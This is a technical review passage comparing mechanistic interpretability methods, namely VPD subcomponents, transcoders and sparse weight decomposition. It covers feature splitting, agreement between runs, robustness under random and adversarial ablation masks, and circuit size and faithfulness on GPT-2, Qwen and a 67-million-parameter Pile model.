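A stable count may still be wrong, because it depends on other settings. According to the VPD training advice, too weak a frequency penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents with more mixed meanings. In an earlier SPD result, strengthening the penalty on causal importance also produced something that resembled splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced this to a mathematical bug, apparently in a function that allowed negative importances. The capacity test shows that VPD's count doesn't simply follow the size a researcher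 chooses, which is an advantage over transcoders, but it doesn't show that the model has about 7,000 parts.

The subcomponents found also depend on the choice of text. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same model for just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and found 77 subcomponents, whereas these prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. One reason for the difference is that two subcomponents can merge into one if they are always active together, in constant proportion, on the chosen text.

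### Are the extra transcoder features really splits?

More live features could also mean that a larger dictionary captures something new. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the output directions of units in smaller and larger decompositions. They counted two units as a match if the cosine between their directions was above 0.5, and took several matches for one unit as a sign of splitting.

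In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of live features had more than one match in the larger one. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. The pattern was similar for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

This supports the idea that transcoders split features, but the test is loose. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so two features that both match an older one can point in quite different directions. The test also doesn't compare what the features respond to. If one feature responds to "Paris" and another to "Rome", and both write "this is a capital city", they share an output direction without being pieces of a single older feature.

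VPD's figure may also be low because subcomponents with no match count as unsplit, and VPD's subcomponents often differ a good deal between runs, even at the same size. The share of subcomponents with exactly one match would be more informative, but the paper doesn't give it. The flat count from the capacity test is therefore better evidence that VPD doesn't split its subcomponents.

### Agreement between training runs

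Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds. To compare two runs, they matched each unit in the first run to the most similar unit in the second and averaged the cosine similarities. The transcoders had about 4,000 features, with 16 active per token on average.

| What the runs compare | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, standard training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, standard training | 0.61 |
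| VPD, input directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, output directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |

For comparison, VPD's directions scored 0.13 before training and its whole subcomponents scored 0.01. VPD's runs therefore agree far more than by chance, but far less than a standard per-layer transcoder's runs do.

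Whole subcomponents score lower than their directions partly because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the cosine between their output directions times the cosine between their input directions. A per-layer transcoder would also score lower on this stricter measure. If its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine of 0.81, the product would be about 0.65, still more than twice VPD's 0.28.

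The training target seems to affect agreement a great deal. When per-layer transcoders were trained on the model's predictions instead of each layer's output, their agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.44, slightly below VPD's. Many different internal changes can lead to the same next word, whereas matching a layer's output constrains every direction in it. VPD's low agreement may therefore come more from its training target than from decomposing weights. The version of VPD with an added loss on hidden activations could test this, but no agreement score is reported for it.

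### Has VPD found the model's own mechanisms?

In its plain-language account of the method, Goodfire says that if subcomponents meet its four aims, "we can be confident that we've found real, computational structure". The results across seeds don't refute this, but they make it hard to claim that VPD has found the only correct set of parts.

Some disagreement between runs would be harmless. A mechanism may need a matrix of rank two or more, and VPD can divide such a matrix in many ways. For example, one run might split the two-by-two identity matrix along the horizontal and vertical axes, and another might split it along the diagonals. Both runs would have found the same mechanism, but the best cosine between them would be 0.71 for each direction and 0.5 for each whole subcomponent.

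If this were the main cause, grouping the subcomponents into whole mechanisms should raise agreement sharply, but agreement rises only from 0.28 to 0.32. The rise may be small because of the grouping procedure, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully and which can't detect mechanisms whose parts act on different tokens.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also list less harmless causes. Training may stop before it converges, or a run may find a substitute that produces the right output in a different way. The parts may also drift together, so that two attention matrices interact through slightly different directions than in the original model. Adversarial masks should prevent such drift, because each part must still work with the original version of the other. But Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently found that the output directions in the query and key matrices, which determine where attention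 goes, were less reproducible than the rest.

The runs on the two Python prompts agreed strongly across two seeds, especially in the input directions. Decomposing the model for each prompt separately also gave similar results, with 69 of the 77 subcomponents from the joint run having a strong match in at least one of the separate runs. This is encouraging, but two short prompts give each subcomponent few distinct activation vectors as input, so agreement is easier to reach than on the whole Pile.

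High agreement between training runs doesn't prove that a method is right. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, gives essentially the same answer every time if no two singular values are equal. But its directions are always perpendicular, so it could never return five overlapping features in two dimensions. The standard transcoder's agreement score of 0.81 shows that its training reliably leads to similar features, but it doesn't show that the model computes with them.

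Bushnaq and colleagues are more cautious than Goodfire is in its summary. They regard agreement between runs as desirable but less important than faithfulness. If many decompositions are equally faithful, as they suspect, two runs could use different subcomponents and both describe the model correctly, as two sets of axes can describe the same plane. Researchers could test this by checking whether separate runs lead them to the same explanation of a behaviour, even when the vectors differ. Nobody seems to have published such a test for VPD. For now, a subcomponent's label describes part of one decomposition, and a researcher who retrains VPD can't expect to find that part again.

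## Does the model still work when the units marked unused are removed?

When every subcomponent that VPD marks as unneeded is switched off, the 67-million-parameter model still works but predicts noticeably worse. A long enough search can also find combinations of these subcomponents whose removal ruins its predictions. Removing a transcoder's inactive features has no effect, because they already contribute nothing. Transcoders' errors show up elsewhere, so the two methods are hard to compare on this measure.

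### Why units must be removable in any combination

Suppose a model gives the word "yes" a score of 2 on some prompt, with unit A adding 5 to that score and unit B subtracting 5. Removing both leaves the score at 2. Removing only A lowers it to −3, and removing only B raises it to 7.

A and B would pass as unneeded in a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded units at once. Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter rule that requires the output to stay the same whichever of those units one removes, so both A and B count as needed on the prompt.

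The main reason for the stricter rule is that Bushnaq and colleagues want to explain single prompts first and then merge those explanations into an explanation of the whole model. Leaving out both units gives a shorter explanation of the first prompt and still predicts the right score, but it can cause an error after merging. Suppose a second prompt needs A but not B. The merged explanation would then include A and leave out B, which gives the wrong score of 7 on the first prompt. Under the stricter rule, the first prompt's explanation already contains both units, so the merged explanation gives the right score.

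VPD applies the rule to subcomponents, which is stricter than applying it to whole components. If A and B were parts of one component, they would always be present or absent together, so their effects would always cancel. VPD groups subcomponents only after training, so its tests can separate pairs that the grouping would later join. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes real problems.

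### Random and adversarial masks

On an average token, about 9,770 of VPD's live subcomponents are unneeded, and the number of ways to switch these on or off has nearly 3,000 digits. That is too many to try, so VPD tests samples. For a random mask, it draws a new $r$ for each subcomponent on each token, which sets the subcomponent's strength between its importance and 1.

If the gate wrongly gave A and B an importance of 0, a draw of 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B would change the score by 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. The changes average zero over many draws, but their typical size is about 2, so random masks would soon reveal the mistake.

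Random masks are much worse at exposing harm that is spread over many units. Suppose 1,000 unneeded units each change the score by 0.01, half raising it and half lowering it. A random mask typically changes the score by about 0.1, but keeping the 500 units that raise it and removing the rest changes it by 5.

An adversarial mask replaces the random draw with a search. The optimiser calculates which direction of change in each $r$ would make the predictions worse, moves each $r$ slightly that way, and resets any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. For the first pair, a search that starts at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B and moves in steps of 0.1 raises the change from 1 to 5, the worst possible, in four steps.

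A full search on every batch would take a lot of compute. During training, VPD's adversary updates $r$ only three times per batch, but it starts each batch from the previous batch's values. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start a new search with more steps, in case the training search has become stuck at values of $r$ that do little damage. They also found that some masks made predictions worse than random in decompositions trained without an adversary, although the stochastic loss alone had been enough in many toy networks.

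### What the masked model loses

The table gives the cross-entropy of the Pile model under different masks, always without the delta components. The last column expresses this as pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of the original training run the model needed to reach the same cross-entropy.

| Subcomponents present | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
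| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, at random allowed strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, at a strength equal to their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents together reproduce the model almost perfectly, since leaving out the delta components raises the cross-entropy by only 0.01. Also removing the subcomponents marked unused raises it from 2.72 to 2.94, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth, so together they still contribute to the model's predictions. Random masks raise the cross-entropy less, probably because they leave these subcomponents at half strength on average and because VPD trains on such masks directly.

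The compute column makes the losses look larger because a model improves very slowly late in training. The first 0.01 rise in cross-entropy is equivalent to losing almost 18% of the training run. The measure shows that a small change in cross-entropy can represent a lot of learning, but it depends heavily on how long the original model trained.

Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD favourably with a 2024 sparse autoencoder that had 16 million latents. When that autoencoder replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The equivalent figure for VPD is 8% to 27%, with the whole model decomposed.

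The upper end of VPD's range comes from random masks, which leave many unneeded subcomponents partly on. An autoencoder's inactive latents are fully off, so 11.8% is the more comparable figure. The models also differ greatly in size, and Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the comparison assumes both used their training compute about equally efficiently. The small model saw roughly 780 tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20. Training this long flattens the end of the learning curve and probably makes VPD's percentages look worse.

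Results on the same model are more informative than the GPT-4 figure, which is best read as an early result for dictionaries and has little bearing on which method is better now. In the matched-objective test, the best transcoders raised the cross-entropy by 0.18, to about 2.89. This lies between two of VPD's scores in the table and corresponds to between 12% and 27% of the compute, although those transcoders replaced only the MLPs.

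### How much robustness is enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the original predictions after adversarial searches of different lengths. Under random masks, the divergence is about 0.24.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The masked model is therefore moderately accurate after 20 steps, when the text it generates still makes some sense. After 160 steps its predictions are much worse than uniform guessing.

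Bushnaq and colleagues argue that no decomposition should completely satisfy the every-combination rule, which this result clearly seems to violate. Their reason resembles the example with 1,000 small effects. In theoretical models of superposition, a layer holds more circuits than neurons, and each inactive circuit adds a little noise. The noise mostly cancels, so the model works and it is natural to call those circuits unused. But an unrestricted adversary can change the output by keeping only the circuits whose noise points one way. To pass the test, a decomposition would have to mark nearly every circuit as needed, which would defeat its purpose.

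They propose a practical standard instead. Someone might want to erase part of a model's knowledge of biology by removing subcomponents that matter only in biological texts. The edited model should behave normally on everything else. A mask undermines this plan if it does damage on many unrelated texts, but not if it does damage only because it happens to fit the noise on one unrelated sentence.

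For this reason, the evaluation forces the adversary to use the same values of $r$ for all the texts in a batch. The divergences in the table come from searches with this restriction, on batches of 128 texts with 512 tokens each. A single set of values ruined the predictions on about 65,000 tokens, which is hard to explain as noise on individual sentences. However, the search chose a separate value for each of 38,912 subcomponents, so it may have fitted peculiarities of that batch.

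Applying the masks from one batch to new texts would help settle this. If the masks still ruined the predictions, the decomposition would have the systematic flaw that the practical standard is meant to exclude. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The training adversary's values carry over between batches, and its final divergence was only 0.57, which hints that there is no such flaw, but VPD had trained against exactly those values.

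Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge their decomposition is less robust than they would like and think much better results are possible. They are also unsure whether it is robust enough for merging explanations of single prompts, which was the original reason for the rule.

### Why a transcoder passes automatically

An inactive transcoder feature has an activation of zero, so its decoder vector adds nothing to the transcoder's output. Deleting any number of inactive features therefore leaves the output unchanged. This is true of every transcoder, even one with random weights unrelated to the model.

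Unlike a dictionary feature, a subcomponent is part of the original weights, so it responds to every activation vector it receives, even on tokens where the gate gives it an importance of 0. The model has to work whether that response is kept or removed.

A transcoder loses accuracy as soon as it replaces the MLP, because its active features do not reproduce the MLP's output exactly (reconstruction error). Removing inactive features afterwards adds nothing to the loss. VPD can start as a nearly exact copy of the model and lose accuracy as units are removed. Comparing the increase in loss from removing units would therefore always favour the transcoder, while comparing the loss with every unit available would nearly always favour VPD.

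Researchers who use transcoders can hide the shortfall by adding the missing part of the output back on each prompt. Ladner and Althoff (2026) object in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that such patches partly defeat the purpose of finding the model's mechanism. VPD's delta component plays a similar role, but it is one fixed matrix that VPD requires to be removable. The patch is different for every input, and the transcoder describes the layer accurately only while the patch is present.

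### Tests that come closer

A fairer test would bypass the ReLU on randomly chosen inactive features, so that they contribute something, and then check whether the model's output stays roughly the same. Suppose a feature's encoder gives −3 on some token. The ReLU normally turns this into 0, so the feature contributes nothing. With the ReLU bypassed, it would contribute −3 times its decoder vector.

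Bypassing every feature's ReLU would be an unreasonable test for a transcoder that replaces a whole MLP, because it turns the transcoder into a linear map, which can't reproduce a nonlinear layer. The test makes more sense when the transcoder approximates a single weight matrix, because that matrix is also a linear map.

Cao and colleagues built transcoders of this kind and trained some of them with a version of VPD's random masks. These masks always kept active features on, and randomly either left out each inactive feature or let it write its ungated response. Adding VPD's removal and weight-matching losses generally made the transcoders worse on many measures, so the final method uses neither. Cao and colleagues could not add the adversarial loss without substantially changing the architecture.

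This experiment shows that imposing the requirement on a transcoder has a downside. It doesn't show that the requirement is bad, because the study mainly measures interpretability and editing, and a decomposition could do well on both even if its units aren't safe to remove in any combination. The same losses had mixed effects on VPD itself.

Ladner and Althoff varied the input instead of removing units, testing sparse autoencoders and transcoders on several open models. They replaced words in a sentence with synonyms, collected the activations at each layer, and considered every point in the region between them. An adversarial search found a large mismatch between the layer and its replacement in this region. That mismatch is a lower bound on the worst case, and a formal verification method gave an upper bound.

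In GPT-2, both numbers rose in later layers, so the growing mismatch did not come from an overcautious calculation. Transcoders generally had larger mismatches than sparse autoencoders, as expected, because transcoders must reproduce a computation while autoencoders only have to copy their input. Retraining a layer-6 autoencoder to account for the worst case lowered the guaranteed limit by about 90%, so dictionaries, like VPD, can evidently become more robust with this kind of training.

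These results measure errors in one layer's output, so they can't be compared with VPD's divergences, which measure errors in the model's predictions. The test would also have the opposite bias if applied to VPD, because VPD's subcomponents and delta component add up to the original matrix and therefore match it on every input when all are present. The test would be informative for VPD only if it kept just the subcomponents that the gate selects for each altered input.

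The closest test run on both methods with the same model comes from the matched-objective comparison. It tests whether each replacement still works when its surroundings change, and transcoders trained on predictions failed when the inputs to later layers came from a different arrangement. A natural extension would replace a random subset of the MLPs on each token, since VPD's training already masks random subsets of matrices. Nobody seems to have tried this with transcoders.

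### Circuits that work for the wrong reasons

Removal tests matter most when researchers use them to choose a circuit, a small set of units that is supposed to explain one prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a lenient test can select a circuit that gives the right answer but leaves out most of what the model does.

For example, the six-subcomponent circuit for "The princess lost her crown" gave "her" a higher probability than the original model did, but it failed under adversarial masks. Random masks did not reveal the problem, because they raised the probability of "her" even further, to 0.969. A circuit selected with random masks also failed under adversarial ones. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but can't suppress the pathways that would predict other words. Those pathways were switched off in the test where the circuit outscored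 the original model. A circuit selected with adversarial masks gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under such masks, which is better but still below the original model's 0.586.

This adversary worked on a single sentence, so it may have exploited noise. When selecting circuits, Bushnaq and colleagues limited this by letting the adversary control only subcomponents that the gate had marked as needed somewhere on the prompt. A second example gives evidence that doesn't depend on an adversary.

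In this example, the prompt opens an angle bracket and lists two letters, and the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention output subcomponents in the second layer from the original model lowers this to 0.015. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed them from the circuit and kept everything outside the circuit switched off, the probability stayed at almost 1. This lenient test would have led a researcher to conclude that the attention layer was irrelevant. Under adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 in the original model.

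Studies of other networks support the same conclusion. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searched for circuits in image classifiers by replacing everything outside the circuit with zeros or average values. These circuits did poorly when the replacements could take any value in a continuous range. Circuits found by a method that checked the whole range during the search always passed this test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also used average values, and reports that not all of its circuits meet a stricter standard, which requires a circuit to still work when an irrelevant unit is given any value it takes on ordinary text.

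Bushnaq and colleagues believe the problem affects most published methods for finding circuits. For attribution graphs built from transcoders, it would come from active features that a researcher drops to make the graph readable, not from inactive features, which contribute nothing either way. Getting the right answer with the dropped features off doesn't show that they were unimportant. Two of them might cancel, like A and B, or several might support a competing answer that other features normally suppress.

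We don't know how often this happens. The evidence comes from a few prompts, one small model and circuits chosen by optimising masks. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs by estimating each feature's influence on the output, which is less likely to find a combination that happens to work. One could check such a graph by letting an adversary set the dropped active features to any strength between zero and their normal value. A graph that scored much higher than the original model on the model's own prediction would also be suspect, as the six-subcomponent circuit was.

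Passing this check would show that the graph describes the transcoder well, but not that the transcoder describes the model. Researchers usually test the second claim by changing a feature and observing the effect on the original model's output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this only reduces the problem, because the changed feature still belongs to the transcoder.

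## Which gives smaller circuits at equal accuracy?

No published comparison establishes whether transcoders or VPD give smaller circuits. The closest is *Sparse Weight Decomposition* (Yan et al., 2026), which tested both on single MLP matrices from GPT-2 Small, three Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3.5-27B. The paper's own method, also called Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), needed fewer connections than either. But part of that lead comes from how the paper counts connections, and its circuit tests used a modified version of VPD.

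Circuit size here is the number of units in one fixed set that supports a task across many prompts. It differs from L0, which counts the units active on each token.

### A matrix as two sparse factors

SWD approximates a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros or at least have many of them:

$$W \approx AB = \sum_{i=1}^{m} A_{:,i}\,B_{i,:}, \qquad \|A\|_0 + \|B\|_0 \le K.$$

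Activations are row vectors, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts nonzero entries. Column $i$ of $A$ is the direction that unit $i$ reads, and row $i$ of $B$ is the direction it writes. Each unit is thus a rank-one matrix, like a VPD subcomponent, but with a limited number of connections. The budget $K$ sets the sparsity, $s = 1 - K/\|W\|_0$.

On GPT-2 Small, SWD splits the output matrix of the ninth MLP, which maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 residual stream coordinates, into 768 units. At $s = 0.5$, the published settings imply that the average unit reads from 1,344 neurons and writes to 192 coordinates, a total of 1,536 connections. At $s = 0.75$, the average is 768 connections. A transcoder feature or VPD subcomponent for the same matrix normally has all 3,840 possible connections.

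The solver improves one factor at a time while holding the other fixed, and drops small entries to stay within the budget. Its objective is to preserve the matrix's outputs on a sample of ordinary text. A variant approximates the weights directly, without using any text.

SWD has no gate, so every unit responds to every token in proportion to how much of its reading direction is present. The fitting does not reward using few units on a given input. SWD also has only as many units as the smaller dimension of the matrix, so it could not have recovered five features from the two-dimensional toy model of superposition. It is designed to give each unit few connections, which is a different goal from those of VPD and transcoders.

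*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trained language models with most weights set to zero and found compact circuits for simple tasks. This motivated SWD, which looks for similarly sparse connections in a model that has already been trained normally.

### Equal accuracy, and the VPD loss that missed it

Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time and aimed to match the replacements' cross-entropy on held-out text to within 0.001. The table shows the increase in cross-entropy over the original model for the versions they used in the circuit tests.

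| Model | SWD, $s=0.5$ | Narrower transcoder | Wider transcoder | Modified VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.0012 | 0.0017 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0007 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 | 0.0012 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0007 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 | 0.0009 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0007 | 0.0018 |

The transcoders have 3,072 and 12,288 features on the first four models, and 24,576 and 49,152 on the largest. VPD has 3,072 subcomponents on GPT-2 and 12,288 on the others.

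The match is closest on GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, the only models where VPD is within 0.001 of both transcoders. On Qwen3.5-27B, the gap between VPD and SWD is clearly outside the tolerance, and Yan and colleagues keep VPD there only as a reference. These differences are still very small, since an increase of 0.002 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 0.2%. A larger concern is that two replacements can be equally accurate on ordinary text but differ on the task used to test a circuit.

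On GPT-2, no checkpoint of VPD trained with its original loss on the model's predictions met the matching rule, even after 1.6 billion tokens of training. Yan and colleagues therefore report how well this version of VPD replaces the matrix but leave it out of the circuit tests. Cao and colleagues also got poor results with this loss on single matrices.

Yan and colleagues attribute the failure to the original loss targeting the model's predictions rather than the matrix's output. That would explain a poor match at the matrix, but not why this version also had the highest KL divergence from the original model's predictions, the quantity its loss is meant to reduce.

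The matrix has a rank of at most 768, so VPD's 3,072 rank-one parts can reproduce it exactly if all of them stay at full strength. The shortfall must therefore come from the pressure to switch parts off or from trouble in training.

The circuit tests use VPD-Recon-CI, a version of VPD that keeps the rank-one subcomponents and learned causal importances. It scales each subcomponent by its importance and minimizes the squared error of the matrix's output, with a penalty that keeps the importances low. As Yan and colleagues describe it, the objective omits the random and adversarial masks that Bushnaq and colleagues use. The circuit tests therefore evaluate VPD's kind of unit with a learned gate, but they provide little evidence about units trained to withstand removal in any combination.

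### How the circuits are chosen and scored

GPT-2 faced four tasks:

- **Greater-than:** complete a span of years with a later year, as in "from 1732 to 17…".
- **Indirect object:** after a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", predict "Mary".
- **Docstring:** predict the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.
- **Gendered pronoun:** choose the pronoun that fits a name.

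The Qwen models skipped the greater-than task because its answers are not single tokens for them.

For each prompt, the margin $g$ is the average score of the correct answers minus the average score of the wrong ones. Yan and colleagues rank unit $i$ by

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; z_i\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}\right)\right],$$

where $z_i$ is the unit's activation. The product inside the brackets estimates how much the unit adds to the margin, and negative values count as zero. They rank the units once on training prompts, take the top $k$ for various values of $k$, and score these sets on separate test prompts.

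Let $Q$ be the average margin of a model on the test prompts. A circuit $S$ gets two scores:

$$\text{Sufficiency}(S) = \frac{Q(M_{\text{keep}(S)})}{Q(M_{\text{all}})}, \qquad \text{Necessity drop}(S) = Q(M_{\text{all}}) - Q(M_{\text{remove}(S)}).$$

$M_{\text{all}}$ is the model with the replacement matrix and all its units. $M_{\text{keep}(S)}$ leaves the circuit $S$ unchanged and fixes every other unit of that matrix at its average activation. $M_{\text{remove}(S)}$ fixes the circuit's units at their average activations and leaves the others unchanged. If the margin is 3 for $M_{\text{all}}$, 2.7 for $M_{\text{keep}(S)}$ and 1.8 for $M_{\text{remove}(S)}$, then sufficiency is $2.7/3 = 0.9$ and the necessity drop is $3 - 1.8 = 1.2$. The results give the fewest units, and the fewest connections, that reach each target value.

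A circuit can score high on sufficiency even if its units contribute little, because the rest of the model keeps working. If the replaced matrix contributes only 0.1 to a margin of 3, a circuit with no units scores about 0.97. The matrix may also have mattered little on the docstring task, where three units from the SWD variant fitted without text reached a sufficiency of 0.96. An empty circuit's score would show how much the matrix matters, but the published results don't seem to include one. The necessity drop is more informative here, because removing units can't lower the margin much if the matrix hardly affects it.

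### Transcoders against VPD

SWD reached comparable sufficiency and necessity with fewer connections than the transcoders and VPD-Recon-CI on all five models. On GPT-2 it also generally needed fewer units. Yan and colleagues plot circuit sizes as curves and compare each of the other methods with SWD, but they don't rank transcoders and VPD against each other. Their code release includes the data behind the plots, so readers could compute that ranking for each task and target.

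On a single matrix, transcoders and VPD rank in the same order whether we count units or connections. A transcoder feature and a VPD subcomponent have vectors of the same two lengths, and their entries are normally all nonzero, so each unit has the same number of connections. If 48 features and 60 subcomponents reached the same target on the GPT-2 matrix, VPD would need 25% more units and 25% more connections. The choice of count could reverse the order when transcoders replaced whole MLPs in the 67-million-parameter model.

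The ranking would still be weak evidence of which method explains an individual prompt more briefly. Suppose the pronoun task uses 50 female names, and a transcoder has a separate feature for each. Only one of these features is active on any prompt, but a circuit for the whole task may need all 50. A broad unit that responds to every female name would count once. Feature splitting can therefore enlarge a transcoder's task circuits even when its L0 is low. SWD's units respond on every prompt, which gives them an advantage on this measure that is unrelated to sparse use.

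### The case for and against counting connections

A reasonable argument for counting connections is that a researcher who explains a unit in terms of the network's neurons has to list the neurons it reads, and a list of 20 is much easier to check than a list of 3,072. If researchers counted only units, a method could also get a smaller count by packing more computation into each one.

But the SWD units are still far from that short list. At $s = 0.5$, the average unit reads from more than a thousand neurons. Many of these ordinary GPT-2 neurons respond to several unrelated things, so even an exact list of connections would leave much unexplained. In a model trained with sparse weights, the neurons can adapt to having few connections.

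The count is even harder to justify on the writing side. The coordinate axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, because one can rotate them and adjust the surrounding matrices without changing the function the model computes. A vector with 192 nonzero entries would typically have 768 after such a rotation, which would raise the unit's connection count without changing what the unit does.

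Yan and colleagues ran two controls that help separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of splitting the matrix at all. The first is the exact singular value decomposition of the GPT-2 matrix, with all 768 terms. The second, repeated with ten random seeds, uses random perpendicular writing directions, $B = Q$, and sets $A = WQ^{\top}$. This also reproduces the matrix exactly because $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity. Both controls change the model's cross-entropy by only a few millionths, so they are more accurate than any learned replacement.

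Both controls needed more connections than SWD to reach the same sufficiency or necessity. This result partly follows from counting connections, because every control unit has 3,840 of them, which is 2.5 times the SWD average at $s = 0.5$ and five times the average at $s = 0.75$. A control circuit would therefore have 2.5 or five times as many connections as an SWD circuit with the same number of average-sized units, regardless of what the SWD units represent.

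The unit counts are more informative. The two controls were competitive with SWD on the indirect-object task and at low necessity targets on the docstring task. SWD needed fewer units in most other cases, so its units seem to concentrate task-relevant computation better than random directions do. But the indirect-object results call for caution about the test, because a random basis can yield a competitively small circuit even though there is no reason to think it captures the model's mechanisms.

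### Small circuits and cancellation

As in the earlier ablation tests, a circuit may be small because it leaves out units that lower the margin. Suppose six units contribute 3, 2, 2, −2, −2 and −2 to the margin, for a total of 1. The first unit alone contributes three times as much as the whole matrix, so a one-unit circuit easily passes the sufficiency test, even though it omits two helpful units and all three opposing ones. The ranking formula makes such circuits more likely because it favors units that raise the margin and gives no credit to those that lower it.

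*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, shows that pruning can find a small, accurate circuit for a rule the model had no reason to learn. The post reproduces the main results on weight-sparse transformers, then changes the pronoun task so that the correct next word is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed this rule with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for similar performance on the real pronoun task.

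That pruning method searched directly for the set of nodes with the lowest task loss. Yan and colleagues rank units once and never search over combinations, so they have much less opportunity to find such a circuit. Running the nonsense task on SWD, transcoder and VPD units would show how easily ranking can still find one. It would also give each method a baseline, since a circuit for a real task should be much smaller than one for a task the model never learned.

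### Does the result depend on the ablation value?

The average activation is only one possible replacement value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that scores for a known indirect-object circuit changed when the researchers used values from other prompts instead of averages, or cut connections instead of whole nodes. Zero is a common alternative, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary, since a component's neutral state may lie elsewhere. This objection is weaker for a transcoder feature, which is at zero on most tokens.

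Yan and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 test with zeros, keeping the same replacements, rankings and candidate circuits. SWD again needed fewer connections. Among circuits with a sufficiency of at least 1, the sparser SWD setting needed the fewest on all four tasks. On the greater-than task, it needed 12,303 connections, compared with 184,320 for the transcoder with 3,072 features.

This fifteenfold gap comes mostly from the size of the units. The transcoder's figure is exactly 48 features at 3,840 connections each, and the SWD figure is almost exactly 16 units of average size. So the transcoder circuit probably has about three times as many units, each with about five times as many connections.

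The two replacements weren't equally accurate, either. SWD at $s = 0.75$ raises the cross-entropy by 0.0083, compared with 0.0005 for this transcoder, so the fifteenfold gap, the largest published, doesn't measure SWD's advantage at equal accuracy. An increase of 0.0083 is still small, though, and SWD also led at the matched setting.

The rerun also doesn't fix the cancellation problem, because it still removes all the excluded units at once. A commenter on the LessWrong post recommends removing them randomly or adversarially instead, but nobody seems to have tried this on these circuits.

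### Replacing the whole MLP

Transcoders usually imitate a complete MLP, but in the single-matrix test they had to imitate one linear map. Yan and colleagues therefore also compared the methods on the complete ninth MLP of GPT-2. The transcoder had 24,576 features. VPD-Recon-CI had 3,072 components and learned to match the MLP's output. SWD split both weight matrices and kept the original nonlinearity between them.

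Three replacements were again similarly accurate. SWD raised the cross-entropy by 0.0040, and the transcoder and VPD-Recon-CI each raised it by 0.0035. VPD with its original loss remained the least accurate replacement after a billion tokens, and Yan and colleagues again excluded it from the circuit tests.

The results were mixed this time. SWD often needed fewer connections to reach the same necessity drop, but the transcoder was competitive in several of the comparisons by number of units and by sufficiency. Yan and colleagues do not say how VPD-Recon-CI ranked against the transcoder here.

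Unit size helps explain the change. A transcoder feature for a whole MLP of this width has 1,536 connections, the same as an average SWD unit in the output matrix at $s = 0.5$. The transcoder no longer has 2.5 times as many connections per unit, and SWD loses much of its clear lead. The transcoder in this test was also wider than the two in the single-matrix test on GPT-2, so unit size may not be the only cause.

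SWD faces a further difficulty in a whole MLP, because units of the first matrix combine before the nonlinearity and ranking them one at a time misses their interactions. Yan and colleagues compared the effect of removing both units in a pair with the sum of their separate effects, for 8,128 pairs of units in the same layer. They used factors from a separate replacement of the whole model. The mismatch averaged about 9% of the typical size of the separate effects and reached 22% for one pair. A transcoder's features add up linearly in its output, so this problem does not arise within the replaced layer.

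SWD's approximation errors also accumulate as it replaces more of the model. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 gave a cross-entropy of 3.90, and Yan and colleagues had to fine-tune the nonzero entries to reduce it to 3.44. *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints* lists the fine-tuned version's cross-entropy as 0.15 above the original model's. The test did not include transcoders or VPD, so it does not show which method would give smaller circuits across several layers.

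### Are the smaller circuits easier to understand?

Cao and colleagues describe sparse weight decomposition as limited in interpretability, but their experiments do not include it. In a small check of interpretability, Yan and colleagues took six highly ranked units from a greater-than circuit in GPT-2 and had a language model label each from the 20 passages that activated it most. Four labels concerned numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits the task. The other two were punctuation and species names.

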